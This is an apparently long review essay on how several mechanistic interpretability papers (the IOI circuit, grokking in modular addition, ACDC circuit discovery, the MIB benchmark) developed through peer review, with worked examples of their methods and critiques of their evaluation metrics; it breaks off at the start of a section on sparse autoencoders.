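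The ICLR reviewers could not have prompted these changes, which came before ICLR released its reviews on 5 November. Workshop reviewers may have said that the paper claimed too much, and so may some of the eleven people the researchers thanked for feedback, including Neel Nanda and Lawrence Chan. The team may also have made the changes unprompted, since they could have recounted the heads themselves and seen that "logical reasoning" overstates what it takes to find the name that occurs once.

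ICLR's page for *Interpretability in the Wild* still shows an older abstract than the preprint does, so anyone who assumed that the conference page had the later text would get the order of events backwards.

### Reviewer jy1a and the decision

The ICLR reviewers prompted changes to the paper, according to Chan, an interpretability researcher who helped with the rebuttals. Chan is an interested party, but he mostly credits the paper's critic, an anonymous reviewer labelled jy1a on OpenReview.

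In the official review, jy1a objected to the definition of the task. The problem is visible in the preprint's introduction, where the researchers say that the sentence about John and Mary "should be completed with" Mary. They later define the task as predicting the indirect object as the final token. Most readers would take this to mean that the model has to produce "Mary", but the circuit analysis measures only whether Mary gets a higher score than John. A model that gave Mary a probability of 2% and John 0.1% would do well on that measure but would almost never complete the sentence correctly.

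The researchers were open about the difference, reporting the 49% probability next to the 99.3% ranking figure, but the task they described went beyond what the circuit explained. The distinction still makes results hard to compare. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports GPT-2 small's accuracy on IOI as 79.7%, about 20 points below the ranking figure. The likeliest reason is a stricter standard that requires "Mary" to be the model's top choice among all tokens, although different prompts could also contribute.

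Chan agreed with the objection. He recalls that the paper made the definition clear only near the end of the process, thanks to this reviewer's efforts. ICLR's deadline for uploading revisions was 18 November.

After the authors' rebuttal, jy1a replied with a further point, about the use of the mean logit difference. The faithfulness test averages the model's results, averages the circuit's results, and compares the two averages. Errors in opposite directions can therefore cancel out. Take four sentences with these invented logit differences:

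| Sentence | Full model | Circuit alone | Absolute gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 7 | 3 |
| 3 | 3 | −1 | 4 |
| 4 | 2 | 7 | 5 |
| Mean | 3.5 | 3.5 | 4 |

Both averages are 3.5, so the faithfulness gap is zero and the circuit looks perfect. Yet it is wrong by at least 3 on every sentence, and in the third it prefers John. Averaging the absolute gaps gives 4, which is more than the model's own mean score. In general, with m(X) for the model's logit difference on sentence X and c(X) for the circuit's,

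|E[m(X) − c(X)]| ≤ E[|m(X) − c(X)|]

so the stricter measure can never make a circuit look better. Chan confirmed that the IOI circuit does not hold up well under it.

ICLR announced on 21 January 2023 that it had accepted the paper. In their comment, the programme chairs said the reviewers' main concerns were a thin limitations section and a few claims that the evidence didn't support. They asked for a stronger and more critical discussion of limitations, and for a substantial rewrite to either justify the claims or tone them down.

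The preprint supports both concerns. Its general discussion of limitations is one short paragraph, where the researchers note that they don't understand several components and that GPT-2 small is far smaller than the best models. Elsewhere they list checks on the Duplicate Token and Induction Heads that they skipped for lack of time. The abstract presents the work as evidence that "a mechanistic understanding of large ML models is feasible". But the only larger model they examined was GPT-2 medium, in a preliminary analysis, and some of the heads that directly affected its output didn't attend to the two names. That suggests more complicated behaviour and gives little support to a claim about large models.

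Chan says that review considerably softened several strong claims besides the definition of the task. His account is better evidence of the reviewers' influence than the change from 28 heads to 26, which came before the review.

### The objections in the light of later tests

Chan accepted jy1a's point about averages but still thinks the mean logit difference was the right measure for this paper. He argues that part of the variation between sentences is noise, which someone who wants to know why a model performs well doesn't need to explain. Otherwise, they would also have to explain every output of a randomly initialised network that does nothing interesting. He adds that this defence depends on the purpose, because explaining a model's average success is not enough for anyone studying its failures.

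*Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* is a study of the latter kind. It uses IOI partly because GPT-2 small gets some prompts right and others wrong, and an average hides these differences. The reviewer's objection is therefore decisive against the claim that the circuit explains how the model does the task on each sentence, but much weaker against the more modest claim that the circuit explains why the model prefers the right name on average.

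Wang's team had reason to think that the sentences differed in more than noise. They reported that the logit difference had a standard deviation of about 40%, and they had no good hypothesis for why. They suspected that the model uses slightly different circuits for different templates, and that the circuit they found was the one most active across the whole set. The meaning of a sentence could also matter, but nothing in the circuit responds to it. If Elizabeth decides to give someone a bone, the recipient might be a dog, whereas a kiss makes a person's name more likely.

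Alexandre Variengien, a co-author of the paper, ran a stricter test using causal scrubbing, a method Redwood had developed that was partly inspired by the IOI work. Causal scrubbing replaces an activation with one from another input wherever the proposed explanation implies that the swap shouldn't matter. If the explanation is correct, the model's performance should hold up. Mean ablation only swaps in a constant, which the team had already found can leave useful information behind.

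Variengien ran two versions. In the more permissive one, he left all the MLPs along the circuit's paths untouched, as the paper had treated them as black boxes. The scrubbed model kept 50% of the original logit difference, with a standard deviation of 57 percentage points. In the stricter one, he specified more exactly how information reached the Name Movers and preserved only direct interactions between the circuit's heads. The scrubbed model kept 22%, with a standard deviation of 64 points.

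Both results are well below the 87% in the paper. The spread is as serious a problem, because if the values were roughly normally distributed, the scrubbed model would have preferred the wrong name in about a fifth of the sentences in the first version and over a third in the second. So the explanation leaves out something important, and it leaves out more for some sentences than for others, as one would expect from jy1a's second objection.

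Causal scrubbing grew out of the project, so neither the authors nor the reviewers can fairly be blamed for not running this test. But the result shouldn't have surprised a careful reader of the preprint, which already reported that the greedy search had found large gaps between the circuit and the model.

Chan also worries about percentages like these, a concern that applies to most circuit research on real models. Suppose random guessing on some task gives a loss of 10, the full model achieves 2.1, and the explained part of the model achieves 2.6. The explanation then recovers 7.4 of the 7.9 points of improvement, or about 94%. But a model a hundred or a thousand times smaller might also achieve a loss of 2.6. In that case, the explanation would have missed whatever makes the larger model better, despite its high score.

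The paper also offers some evidence on how far the circuit applies beyond its 15 templates. The researchers knew that the model relies on detecting duplicates, so they added a sentence that repeated the indirect object as well. In a prompt where John and Mary go to the store and John then gives someone milk, for example, they inserted "Mary had a good day" between the two events. With this change, the model preferred John over Mary 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. In a control where the extra sentence repeated the subject, the figure was 0.4%, so the added text alone wasn't responsible.

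The team presented these sentences as a practical use of the circuit, but conceded that someone could have found them without it. The result supports their account, because repeating Mary's name does make the model err more often. But it also shows that the three-step algorithm is incomplete. Both names now occur twice, so the second step should remove both and leave no name to output. GPT-2 small still rated Mary the likelier name in more than three quarters of cases, so it must have some other way of telling the names apart. The researchers wrote that these prompts went beyond their analysis. An explanation that holds only for a narrow set of prompts reveals less about the model as a whole.

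The choice of task made this more likely. Wang's team called their approach "streetlight interpretability", meaning they had picked a clearly defined behaviour because they expected to be able to explain it. Chan thought this was reasonable for such an early attempt but still counted it as a weakness. He thought the field's reliance on algorithmic tasks may have drawn attention away from the loose heuristics and memorised patterns behind much of what language models do.

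Despite these gaps, the circuit became a standard test case, including for Conmy's later attempt to automate the search for circuits. Nanda, in *A Walkthrough of Interpretability in the Wild*, called it "maybe the third example of a well understood circuit in a real model".

### Two views of the review

Reviewer jy1a, an outsider to the project, had read the paper closely enough to notice that it described one task and measured another. Chan, whose research community had published most of its work without peer review, lists jy1a's two comments among the reasons he came to think better of the process.

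Nanda counted the paper among his favourites of 2022 but didn't find it easy to read, and he tends to send people elsewhere to learn its techniques. He guessed that it had suffered somewhat from trying to conform to peer review. If he is right, most of the harm probably came before the reviews, from writing with reviewers in mind. The preprint already had its dense formal definitions and thirteen appendices before ICLR released any reviews, and jy1a and the chairs mainly asked for a clearer definition and a franker account of the paper's limits.

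## Grokking and modular addition at ICLR 2023

Nanda, who suspected that peer-review conventions had harmed the IOI paper, had his own paper at the same conference. He and his colleagues trained small transformers, the type of network behind GPT-2, to add numbers modulo a prime. They worked out the algorithm these networks learn, then used it to track what happens inside a network during the long delay before it generalises. Nanda had published the core of this research on a forum in August 2022 as an explanation of this delayed generalisation, known as grokking. The conference paper presented grokking as a case study in a broader argument about abilities that appear suddenly.

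### Adding numbers on a circle

Addition modulo P wraps around like the hours on a clock. The paper's main network used P = 113, but P = 7 is easier to follow. The numbers 0 to 6 then sit at equal intervals around a circle, about 51.4° apart. Adding the angles for 5 and 4, 257° and 206°, gives 463°. Subtracting a full turn leaves 103°, the position of 2, which is the remainder when 9 is divided by 7.

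The network represents each angle by its cosine and sine. Let w = 2πk/P, where the whole number k is a frequency that sets how many steps around the circle each number takes. The algorithm then has four steps:

1. The embedding matrix converts a into cos(wa) and sin(wa), and does the same for b. This is easy because the matrix has a separate column for every possible input, so it works as a lookup table and can hold any function.
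2. The attention heads and the MLP multiply these values together and combine them:

   cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

   sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)
3. For every candidate answer c, the output matrices compute

   cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))sin(wc)

   which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the correct answer.
4. The network adds up these scores over several frequencies and chooses the candidate with the highest total.

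For 5 + 4 modulo 7 with k = 1, the cosine and sine are −0.22 and −0.97 for 5, and −0.90 and −0.43 for 4. Step 2 gives (−0.22)(−0.90) − (−0.97)(−0.43) ≈ −0.22 for the cosine of the sum, and 0.97 for its sine. Step 3 then produces these scores:

| Candidate c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |

One frequency is enough to identify the correct answer, but with 113 candidates some wrong answers score very close to the maximum. For example, 50 + 70 is 7 modulo 113. At frequency 14, the correct answer scores 1 and the wrong answer 15 scores 0.998, but at frequency 35, 15 scores −0.990. The main network used frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. With equal weights, the correct answer would score 5 in total and 15 would score about 1.4.

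The multiplication in step 2 is the difficult part, because most of a network's operations are additions. Two of the four attention heads do some of it by multiplying an attention weight that depends on the inputs by a value that also depends on them. The MLP does more, even though its only nonlinear operation, ReLU, just replaces negative numbers with zero. Nanda wrote in his forum post that this surprised him. He found that ReLU applied to 0.5 + cos(wa) + cos(wb) is approximately

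0.71 + 0.695 cos(wa) + 0.695 cos(wb) + 0.43 cos(wa)cos(wb)

so cutting off the negative part of a sum creates the product that the network needs.

### How well the explanation fits

The main network had one layer with four attention heads and 512 MLP neurons. Nanda and colleagues trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers, using weight decay, which continually shrinks the weights. It grokked after about 10,000 epochs, or passes through the training data.

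Several results support the proposed algorithm. Ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies, approximate the matrix that converts MLP activations into output scores with an error below 0.55%. When the researchers projected the MLP's activations onto these directions, the predicted functions of a + b explained between 93% and 98% of the variance.

They also replaced the network's output scores with a weighted sum of the five cosines in step 3. This sum explained 95% of the variance in the original scores. The loss, the measure of error that training minimises, fell from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸, so the remaining 5% had been making the network's predictions slightly worse. When they instead removed the ten directions from the MLP's activations, the loss rose to 5.27, higher than if the network gave all 113 answers equal probability.

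This evidence is much stronger than the evidence for the IOI circuit, because the explanation outperforms the network it explains. The abstract's claim to have "fully" reverse-engineered the algorithm is still slightly overstated. The embedding contains a sixth frequency that the rest of the network barely uses, and Nanda did not know why. Describing each MLP neuron as responding to a single frequency worked well for only 433 of the 512 neurons.

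Four more networks with different random starting weights used the same algorithm, each with its own set of three or four frequencies. After varying the architecture, the prime and the amount of data, the researchers concluded that every network that was trained with weight decay and generalised used some version of the algorithm. Some networks matched the algorithm less closely. In one trained on 80% of the pairs, the cosines explained only 63.9% of the variance in the output scores.

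### Restricted and excluded loss

Once the researchers knew the finished algorithm, they could look for it in saved copies of the network from earlier in training. For this they defined two measures, both based on writing the output scores as a sum of waves in a and b:

- **Restricted loss** is the loss after removing every wave except the constant term and those for cos(w(a+b)) and sin(w(a+b)) at the five key frequencies. If it is low, the general algorithm already works, whatever else the network is doing.
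- **Excluded loss** is the loss on the training examples after removing only those key waves. If it is high, the network depends on the general algorithm even for sums that it could have memorised.

A memorised set of answers should be spread over many frequencies, so removing five of them should do it little harm. The two measures divide the main training run into three phases:

| Phase | Epochs | What changes |
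|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | Training and excluded loss fall, while test and restricted loss stay high |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | Excluded loss rises and restricted loss starts to fall, while training and test loss stay flat |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | Test loss drops suddenly, restricted loss keeps falling and the weights shrink sharply |

During the second phase, the network moves from memorised answers to the general algorithm, but its performance on new sums does not visibly improve because the remaining memorisation still produces very bad answers. Test loss drops suddenly only after the network has learned the general algorithm, when weight decay removes what is left of the memorised solution.

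This is good evidence against an earlier suggestion that training moves at random among solutions that fit the training data until it finds one that generalises, because a random search should show no steady progress beforehand. The researchers also found that without weight decay or another form of regularisation (a pressure towards simpler solutions), the network did not grok and excluded loss did not rise. Dropout, which randomly switches off neurons during training, could replace weight decay, but a penalty on the absolute size of the weights could not.

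Grokking also depended on the amount of training data. The network grokked when it trained on 30% to 50% of the pairs. It generalised immediately with 60% or more, and with 10% or 20% it had still not generalised after 40,000 epochs.

The main text claims that grokking occurs consistently for other primes, but the appendix reports that it did not occur for P = 401, where the networks either generalised at once or never did. The published paper also contains some small errors. One copy of the cosine identity has a wrong term. The appendix also says that weaker weight decay slows grokking, but the figures it gives show the opposite, presumably because the authors swapped two numbers.

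A more serious limitation is that the measures work only in retrospect, because someone has to study the finished network to find the key frequencies. The researchers mention a version that tests all 56 distinct frequencies and takes the highest excluded loss, but it still requires knowing that the network computes with waves. They acknowledge they cannot predict when a sudden change will occur. *Beyond Progress Measures*, a later paper on grokking, describes a progress measure as a smooth function that predicts a model's behaviour, a standard that restricted and excluded loss do not meet. *Understanding AI from the Inside* still calls grokking the controlled setting in which researchers have demonstrated such measures most completely.

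### From phase changes to progress measures

Nanda's main claim in his forum post was instead that grokking is deeply connected to phase changes, by which he meant rapid improvements in some ability during training. He argued that if a network learns a task through a phase change when data is plentiful, it will grok the same task when data is limited and training includes regularisation. He tested this on other small tasks, including five-digit addition with 700 examples.

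He also made a bolder prediction, which he labelled speculation. If large models consist of many circuits, and each one forms in its own phase change, their smooth training curves could be the sum of many small jumps. He closed the post by discussing how the work might help with AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. There he admitted that he had done the project because it fascinated him while he was on holiday, and had justified it afterwards.

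The ICLR paper begins instead with emergent behaviour, meaning new abilities that appear as a model grows or trains for longer. Nanda and colleagues propose that researchers can understand abrupt changes by finding progress measures, which improve smoothly before the change and are causally connected to it. They took this idea from a 2022 paper by Boaz Barak and colleagues, who had derived such a measure from theory for a different task. Their own contribution was to find one by reverse-engineering a trained network.

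That order of presentation reverses the order of discovery. On the podcast AXRP, Nanda said he had tried hard to understand the network at the end of training, and that what happened during training "just fell out". The measures are therefore better for explaining a change than for predicting one.

The main result had changed little since the post, which already contained the algorithm, the five frequencies and the improvement in loss when the cosines replaced the output scores. Nanda had written in the post that he had looked at several models, but not exhaustively. The paper added systematic tests across random starting weights, architectures, primes and types of regularisation. It moved the other small tasks and the explanation of why grokking happens to appendices, and left out the prediction about large models. Little about alignment remained beyond a remark that larger models can suddenly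 start to exploit flaws in their reward.

Reviewers probably did not cause the main change in framing. The paper's contribution statement credits Jacob Steinhardt, a co-author who had written about emergence in AI, with suggesting the progress-measure frame. It also credits Chan with important help on framing and writing, and with much of the analysis of other networks.

The two versions of the abstract differ more subtly. In the version on ICLR's OpenReview page, the authors already argue for progress measures. They end with two general lessons, that researchers can take a trained network apart completely and that doing so greatly helps to explain how it learned. The abstract in the final arXiv paper names the three phases and ends with the finding that, in grokking, the general mechanism grows gradually before the memorising components disappear. The OpenReview version is probably the earlier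 one, but the page was still being edited in March 2023, after acceptance, so it may not be exactly what the reviewers first read.

The new ending is more specific and easier to check against the evidence. It also plays down what Nanda considers the paper's main contribution. In his self-review beneath the post, he said the paper's greatest impact was in proving that researchers could reverse-engineer a non-trivial algorithm from a trained network. He found the algorithm itself and the insights into grokking much less interesting, and thought other people overrated them.

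Some of the material in the appendices has held up well. The researchers suggest there that memorising requires larger weights as the number of training examples grows, while the general algorithm does not. Above a certain amount of data, the general algorithm can reach a given training loss with smaller weights than memorising can, so weight decay favours it. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Varma and colleagues later explained grokking as a competition between two circuits that differ in efficiency under weight decay. They predicted and then observed two new effects. In "ungrokking", a network that has generalised loses the ability after further training on too little data. In "semi-grokking", a network's delayed improvement stops well short of perfect accuracy.

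### Nanda's view of submitting the paper

ICLR accepted the paper in its "notable top 25%" tier. Nanda called the submission his first serious experience of peer review and was unsure whether it had been worthwhile. He thought the process made the writing, ideas and experiments much better and clearer, but attributed this largely to Chan's skill. He regretted that some of the more interesting speculation ended up in an appendix. He found academic conventions tedious and irritating, and was grateful to Chan for doing almost all of the work involved.

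This account does not separate the changes reviewers requested from the improvements Chan made while preparing the paper for them. As with the IOI paper, much of the effect of peer review may have come before the reviews. Nanda judges that effect more favourably here, perhaps because he could compare the result with his own rougher version.

Nanda believed the work had drawn many people into mechanistic interpretability, but that publication probably accounted for less than half of this benefit. He thought its popularity on Twitter, where it received about 300,000 views, did much more to make people aware of it. Acceptance made the work seem more legitimate and made it easier to cite. The paper gained more than 100 citations in under a year, although he discounted many of them as standard references used only to show that the field exists.

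### Other papers on grokking

Alethea Power and colleagues at OpenAI first reported grokking, in a paper that appeared at a workshop but not in a main track. They trained two-layer transformers on several algorithmic tasks and presented the delayed generalisation as an empirical puzzle, without identifying the mechanism. Some of their plots show training steps on a logarithmic scale, which makes the improvement look more abrupt than it was. Nanda and colleagues used a narrower definition, counting a run as grokking only if training and test loss first diverge. This difference may explain some of the disagreement about how common grokking is.

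In *Towards Understanding Grokking*, which NeurIPS accepted in 2022, Ziming Liu and colleagues took an approach closer to physics. They mapped how the outcome of training depends on its settings and distinguished four regimes: comprehension, grokking, memorisation and confusion. In comprehension, a network generalises without a long delay. Useful representations form only in a "Goldilocks zone" that covers comprehension and grokking. The ICLR results are consistent with these findings, since enough data also removed the delay in those experiments. But the findings weaken the case for grokking as a model of emergence, because a delay that disappears with better training settings may have little in common with the sudden appearance of abilities in large models. In a 2023 follow-up, Liu and colleagues found that they could induce or eliminate grokking by controlling the size of the initial weights,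 and also observed it outside algorithmic tasks.

At ICML 2023, Bilal Chughtai, Chan and Nanda extended the method to other group operations in *A Toy Model of Universality*. Addition modulo a prime is one group operation, and another is carrying out two rearrangements of the same objects in succession. They were investigating universality, the hypothesis that different networks learn similar features and circuits when trained on similar tasks. They described a general algorithm for these operations, of which the cosine method is a special case, and found networks using it across several groups. But the components each network learned, and the order in which it learned them, appeared arbitrary, which limits what researchers can infer from analyzing a single network. There was already some sign of this problem in the ICLR paper, where networks settled on different frequencies.

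Ziqian Zhong and colleagues found a more direct limitation in *The Clock and the Pizza*, published at NeurIPS 2023. Small changes to a network's architecture or training settings could lead it to learn a different algorithm for modular addition. The "Clock" is essentially the method in the ICLR paper. In the "Pizza", the network averages the points for a and b on the circle and uses the direction of the midpoint. This direction is harder to use when the two points are far apart, because the midpoint is then closer to the centre. Some networks ran several algorithms in parallel. These results weaken the claim that networks consistently learn one algorithm for this task, though they do not show that Nanda and his co-authors misdescribed their main network. Periodic embeddings were one of the main signs that led Nanda's team to their algorithm, but they occur in both the Clock and the Pizza,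 so they cannot show which of the two a network has learned.

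## Automated circuit discovery at NeurIPS 2023

Wang's team found the IOI circuit by hand, deciding after each patching experiment where to look next. Arthur Conmy, a member of that team, then worked with four new co-authors to automate part of this search. NeurIPS 2023 accepted their paper, *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, as a spotlight. To compare their algorithm with others, they needed to know which circuits were correct, but for language models they could only check against circuits that researchers had found by hand.

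### A workflow in three steps

Conmy and colleagues noticed that several circuit studies had followed much the same procedure:

1. Choose a behaviour, a set of prompts that elicits it, and a metric for how well the model performs it.
2. Divide the model into a graph. The nodes can be whole attention heads and MLPs, or smaller units such as individual neurons, and the edges are the direct routes between them.
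3. Patch activations repeatedly to remove every node and edge that the behaviour doesn't need.

One of their examples is the Greater-Than task, which Michael Hanna, Ollie Liu and Alexandre Variengien had studied. Given "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", GPT-2 small completes the year with 18 or higher. The metric is the total probability of the valid endings minus that of the invalid ones. For patching, Hanna's team wrote corrupted prompts that gave the model no reason to avoid any particular ending.

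The algorithm, ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), handles only the third step. A researcher has to choose the behaviour, prompts, metric and graph beforehand, and then work out what the remaining parts do.

### ACDC on a graph of five edges

ACDC starts with the whole graph and works backwards from the output. At each node it tests the incoming edges one at a time. To remove the edge from w to v, it feeds v the value that w had on a corrupted prompt, while w's other edges carry on as before. It then measures how far the new output is from the full model's, using the KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they move apart. With G for the full model, H for the current graph and H′ for H without the edge, ACDC removes the edge permanently if

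D(G‖H′) − D(G‖H) < τ

where τ is a threshold that the researcher sets.

Take a model with an input I, an early head B, a later head A and an output O. With τ = 0.1 and invented divergences, a run might go like this:

| Edge tested | Divergence before | Divergence without the edge | Rise | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A → O | 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 | Keep |
| B → O | 0 | 0.04 | 0.04 | Remove |
| B → A | 0.04 | 0.70 | 0.66 | Keep |
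| I → A | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.05 | Remove |
| I → B | 0.09 | 0.95 | 0.86 | Keep |

The result is the chain I → B → A → O. With a threshold of 0.7, ACDC would remove B → A, raising the divergence by 0.66, then I → A, raising it by another 0.25, and then I → B, which by that point affects nothing. Only A → O would remain, which is useless because it is cut off from the input, and the divergence would be 0.95. The threshold limits the increase from each removal, but the total increase can be much larger.

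The order of testing can also affect the result. If either of two heads is enough to produce the output, ACDC removes the one it tests first, because the other is sufficient, and then keeps the second. Conmy and colleagues confirmed this on a toy model. The IOI paper's completeness test was meant to detect this situation, but ACDC has no such test.

Using KL divergence addresses one of reviewer jy1a's objections to the IOI paper. The divergence on a single prompt is never negative, so errors on different prompts can't cancel out when ACDC averages them. Conmy and colleagues also had practical reasons for preferring it. When they used a rival method to search for subgraphs with a large logit difference on the IOI task, they got differences as high as 20, which would make the right name roughly 500 million times as probable as the wrong one, a far higher ratio than the full model produces.

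### Scoring against known circuits

The researchers used five circuits as ground truth. Three came from earlier studies of language models: IOI, Greater-Than, and Docstring. In the Docstring task, a small model picks the right variable name while writing documentation for a Python function. The other two circuits came from tiny transformers built with Tracr, a tool that compiles a known program into a network's weights. One calculates the proportion of items so far that are "x", and the other reverses a list.

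The researchers then treated the search as a classification problem, in which a method labels every edge as inside or outside the circuit. A lower threshold keeps more true edges but also more false ones. Plotting the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate over a range of thresholds gives an ROC curve, and the area under it (AUC) is 1 for a perfect method. Random guessing would normally score 0.5, but the researchers drew the curve pessimistically between the points they had tested, so a method that produced few useful graphs could score much lower.

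For competitors they adapted two methods from research on pruning and probing. Subnetwork Probing (SP) uses gradient descent to learn which components to keep. Head Importance Score for Pruning (HISP) ranks components by a gradient-based estimate of their importance and keeps the top k. These AUCs come from a manuscript that predates the final version:

| Task | ACDC | SP | HISP |
|---|---|---|---|
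| IOI | 0.868 | 0.888 | 0.239 |
| Greater-Than | 0.883 | 0.820 | 0.279 |
| Docstring | 0.434 | 0.937 | 0.183 |
| Tracr, proportion | 0.600 | 0.400 | 0.679 |
| Tracr, reverse | 0.200 | 0.416 | 0.656 |
| Average | 0.596 | 0.692 | 0.407 |

ACDC performed worse than SP on average, and the researchers described its performance as competitive but not robust. Results also depended heavily on the metric. When ACDC used each task's own metric instead of KL divergence, its AUC rose to 0.972 on Docstring but fell to 0.461 on Greater-Than and 0.589 on IOI.

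ACDC looks better in the headline result, where it selected 68 of the roughly 32,000 edges in GPT-2 small on Greater-Than, all of which Hanna's team had already found by hand. The 68 edges covered all five types of component in the manual circuit, but only about a quarter of the 262 edges in Conmy and colleagues' reconstruction of it. The run also used the task's own metric, the setting with the AUC of 0.461. The result shows that ACDC can avoid false positives at a well-chosen threshold, but a researcher studying a new behaviour would have no known circuit to help choose one.

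On IOI, the researchers' featured ACDC run took eight minutes on one GPU and found nine heads, all among Wang's 26. It missed the Negative Name Movers, and the researchers contradict themselves on whether it found the Previous Token Heads. Lowering the threshold from 0.0575 to 0.00398 brought in the missing classes and several heads Wang's team did not report. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) credits ACDC with rediscovering "complete circuits" for IOI and Greater-Than, which is more than the researchers claimed.

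### How reliable was the ground truth?

Those extra IOI heads count as false positives only if Wang's team found the whole circuit, and the team had said that its circuit was incomplete. Conmy and colleagues acknowledged that the reference circuits, which people had found by hand, probably included some unnecessary edges and missed some important ones.

They also had to fill in many of the edges themselves. For IOI, they connected every head in one class to every head in the next wherever Wang's team had linked the two classes, which produced 1,041 edges. For Greater-Than, they left out many of the early connections because these would have made up more than half the circuit.

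Docstring is the clearest case of a bad reference. Its discoverers had proposed a set of edges but had no software to test it. When Conmy and colleagues ran it, they got these results:

| Circuit | Edges | KL divergence | Mean logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 1,377 | 0 | 0.48 |
| Reference circuit | 37 | 1.1 | −1.6 |
| ACDC with KL divergence | 34 | 1.2 | −1.7 |
| ACDC with logit difference | 98 | 0.67 | 0.32 |

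The negative values mean that the reference circuit on average favours a wrong variable name. ACDC's 34-edge circuit closely matches it and fails in the same way, while the 98-edge circuit does the task much better but is scored lower for its extra edges. An algorithm could therefore get a perfect score by recovering the reference circuit, even though that circuit doesn't do the task.

The compiled Tracr models avoid this problem because their circuits are known in advance. ACDC recovered both circuits perfectly when it replaced activations with zeros instead of values from corrupted prompts. But using zeros made the circuit it found for the Docstring task far worse, so success on a compiled model is a poor guide to which settings suit a language model.

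Conmy and colleagues also ran a test that needed no reference circuit. They took a two-layer model that can continue a repeated sequence, such as completing "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs" with "ley", and measured how well circuits of different sizes did this. ACDC did slightly better than the other methods for circuits with more than 20 edges. They then scrambled the model's weights so that it lost the ability. A method that still finds a working "circuit" in the scrambled model is probably creating the circuit rather than discovering it, and both SP and HISP did this to some extent when they replaced activations with zeros. This test is better evidence for ACDC than most of the ROC results, though it comes from one very small model.

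### What changed, and whether the format helped

The final version of October 2023 reports much better results for HISP, a competing method. In the tests that used zeros and each task's own metric, HISP's AUC rose from 0.18 to 0.82 on Docstring, from 0.28 to 0.71 on Greater-Than and from 0.23 to 0.84 on IOI. It now beat both ACDC and SP on the last two. These jumps suggest that the researchers had mishandled HISP in the earlier comparison. They also added an appendix on the problem of two interchangeable heads, and another explaining that ACDC tests only a narrow class of the hypotheses that causal scrubbing can handle.

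The claims about automation are less consistent. Early in the paper, Conmy and colleagues promise a tool to "fully automate" the patching step, but in the conclusion they say that the limitations of ACDC and SP prevent this. The abstract also differs between versions. In the preprint, the automated step is identifying the circuit that "implements the specified behavior", while on the conference's website it is finding the connections between units that form a circuit. The website's wording is easier to defend because it doesn't imply that the result accounts for the behaviour. The website's text is undated, so it isn't certain which version came first.

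Reviewers may have asked for some of this, but Conmy and colleagues also had advice from Chan, who had helped with the IOI and grokking papers. They thank Chan for helping to frame their contributions and suggesting several experiments.

Presenting circuit research as an algorithm probably did make it easier to review. Reviewers of the IOI paper had to judge one explanation of one behaviour in one model, whereas reviewers of ACDC could ask familiar questions about baselines, hyperparameters and failure cases, and the answers would be relevant to finding other circuits. An algorithm can also be shown to perform worse than its baselines, but ACDC received a spotlight even though it didn't beat SP overall. Reviewers may have valued its description of the workflow and its attempt at measurement as much as the algorithm. Comparison with other papers is inconclusive, since ROME had an algorithm,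 baselines and much better results against them, but received only a poster at the same conference a year earlier.

### From hand-found circuits to MIB

In the preprint *MIB* (Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark), Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) proposed a way to score circuit-finding methods without treating hand-found circuits as correct. They chose four tasks: IOI, arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions, and school science questions from an existing benchmark. The models range from GPT-2 small to the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. A private test set makes it harder to tune a method to the benchmark.

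The basic measure is faithfulness. Let m(C) be the logit difference when circuit C runs alone, m(N) the full model's and m(∅) the value with every component patched. Then

f(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

so f is 0 if the circuit recovers nothing and 1 if it matches the model. To avoid depending on one threshold, the benchmark asks each method for circuits at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them. With k for the proportion of edges, it computes two scores:

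CPR = ∫ f(Cₖ) dk

CMD = ∫ |1 − f(Cₖ)| dk

CPR is higher for circuits that perform the task well. CMD, for which 0 is best, measures how far a circuit's behavior is from the model's, including the model's mistakes. A circuit without components like the Negative Name Movers might have f = 1.2, which improves its CPR but counts as an error of 0.2 in its CMD. Researchers had been using "faithfulness" for both ideas, and ACDC had trouble with negative heads partly because the two had not been separated.

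Mueller and colleagues also trained a model to perform IOI with a circuit they had specified. This let them score edges against a known answer, as Conmy and colleagues had done with Tracr.

They found that attribution methods and mask-optimisation methods located circuits best. SP is a mask-optimisation method. Attribution methods include attribution patching, which estimates the effect of a patch without carrying it out. It multiplies the difference between a component's normal and corrupted activations by the gradient of the metric, so one gradient calculation covers every component, whereas ACDC needs a separate run for each edge. HISP, as adapted for the ACDC paper, does almost the same calculation but ignores the sign of each estimate. Within months of the spotlight decision, Aaquib Syed, Can Rager and Conmy had applied attribution patching to edges in *Attribution Patching Outperforms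 Automated Circuit Discovery*. Atkinson and Prakash (2024) present that paper alongside the ACDC paper in their class notes, *Automatic Circuit Discovery*.

MIB's scores still depend on the choice of corrupted prompt, which Mueller and colleagues say largely defines the task. For example, if the corrupted prompt swaps one name for a random one, the circuit has to explain why the model prefers the right name to that random name, which is different from explaining why it produces the right name at all. MIB also uses the logit difference again, which ACDC had mostly abandoned, so jy1a's objection to averages applies again if a researcher averages m over the prompts before calculating f.

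## The first sparse autoencoder paper on language models at ICLR 2024

The circuit papers used a network's existing parts, such as attention heads and neurons, as their units of analysis. But neurons make poor units because many are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) looked for better units in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* by training sparse autoencoders on the activations of two small language models.

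### Superposition

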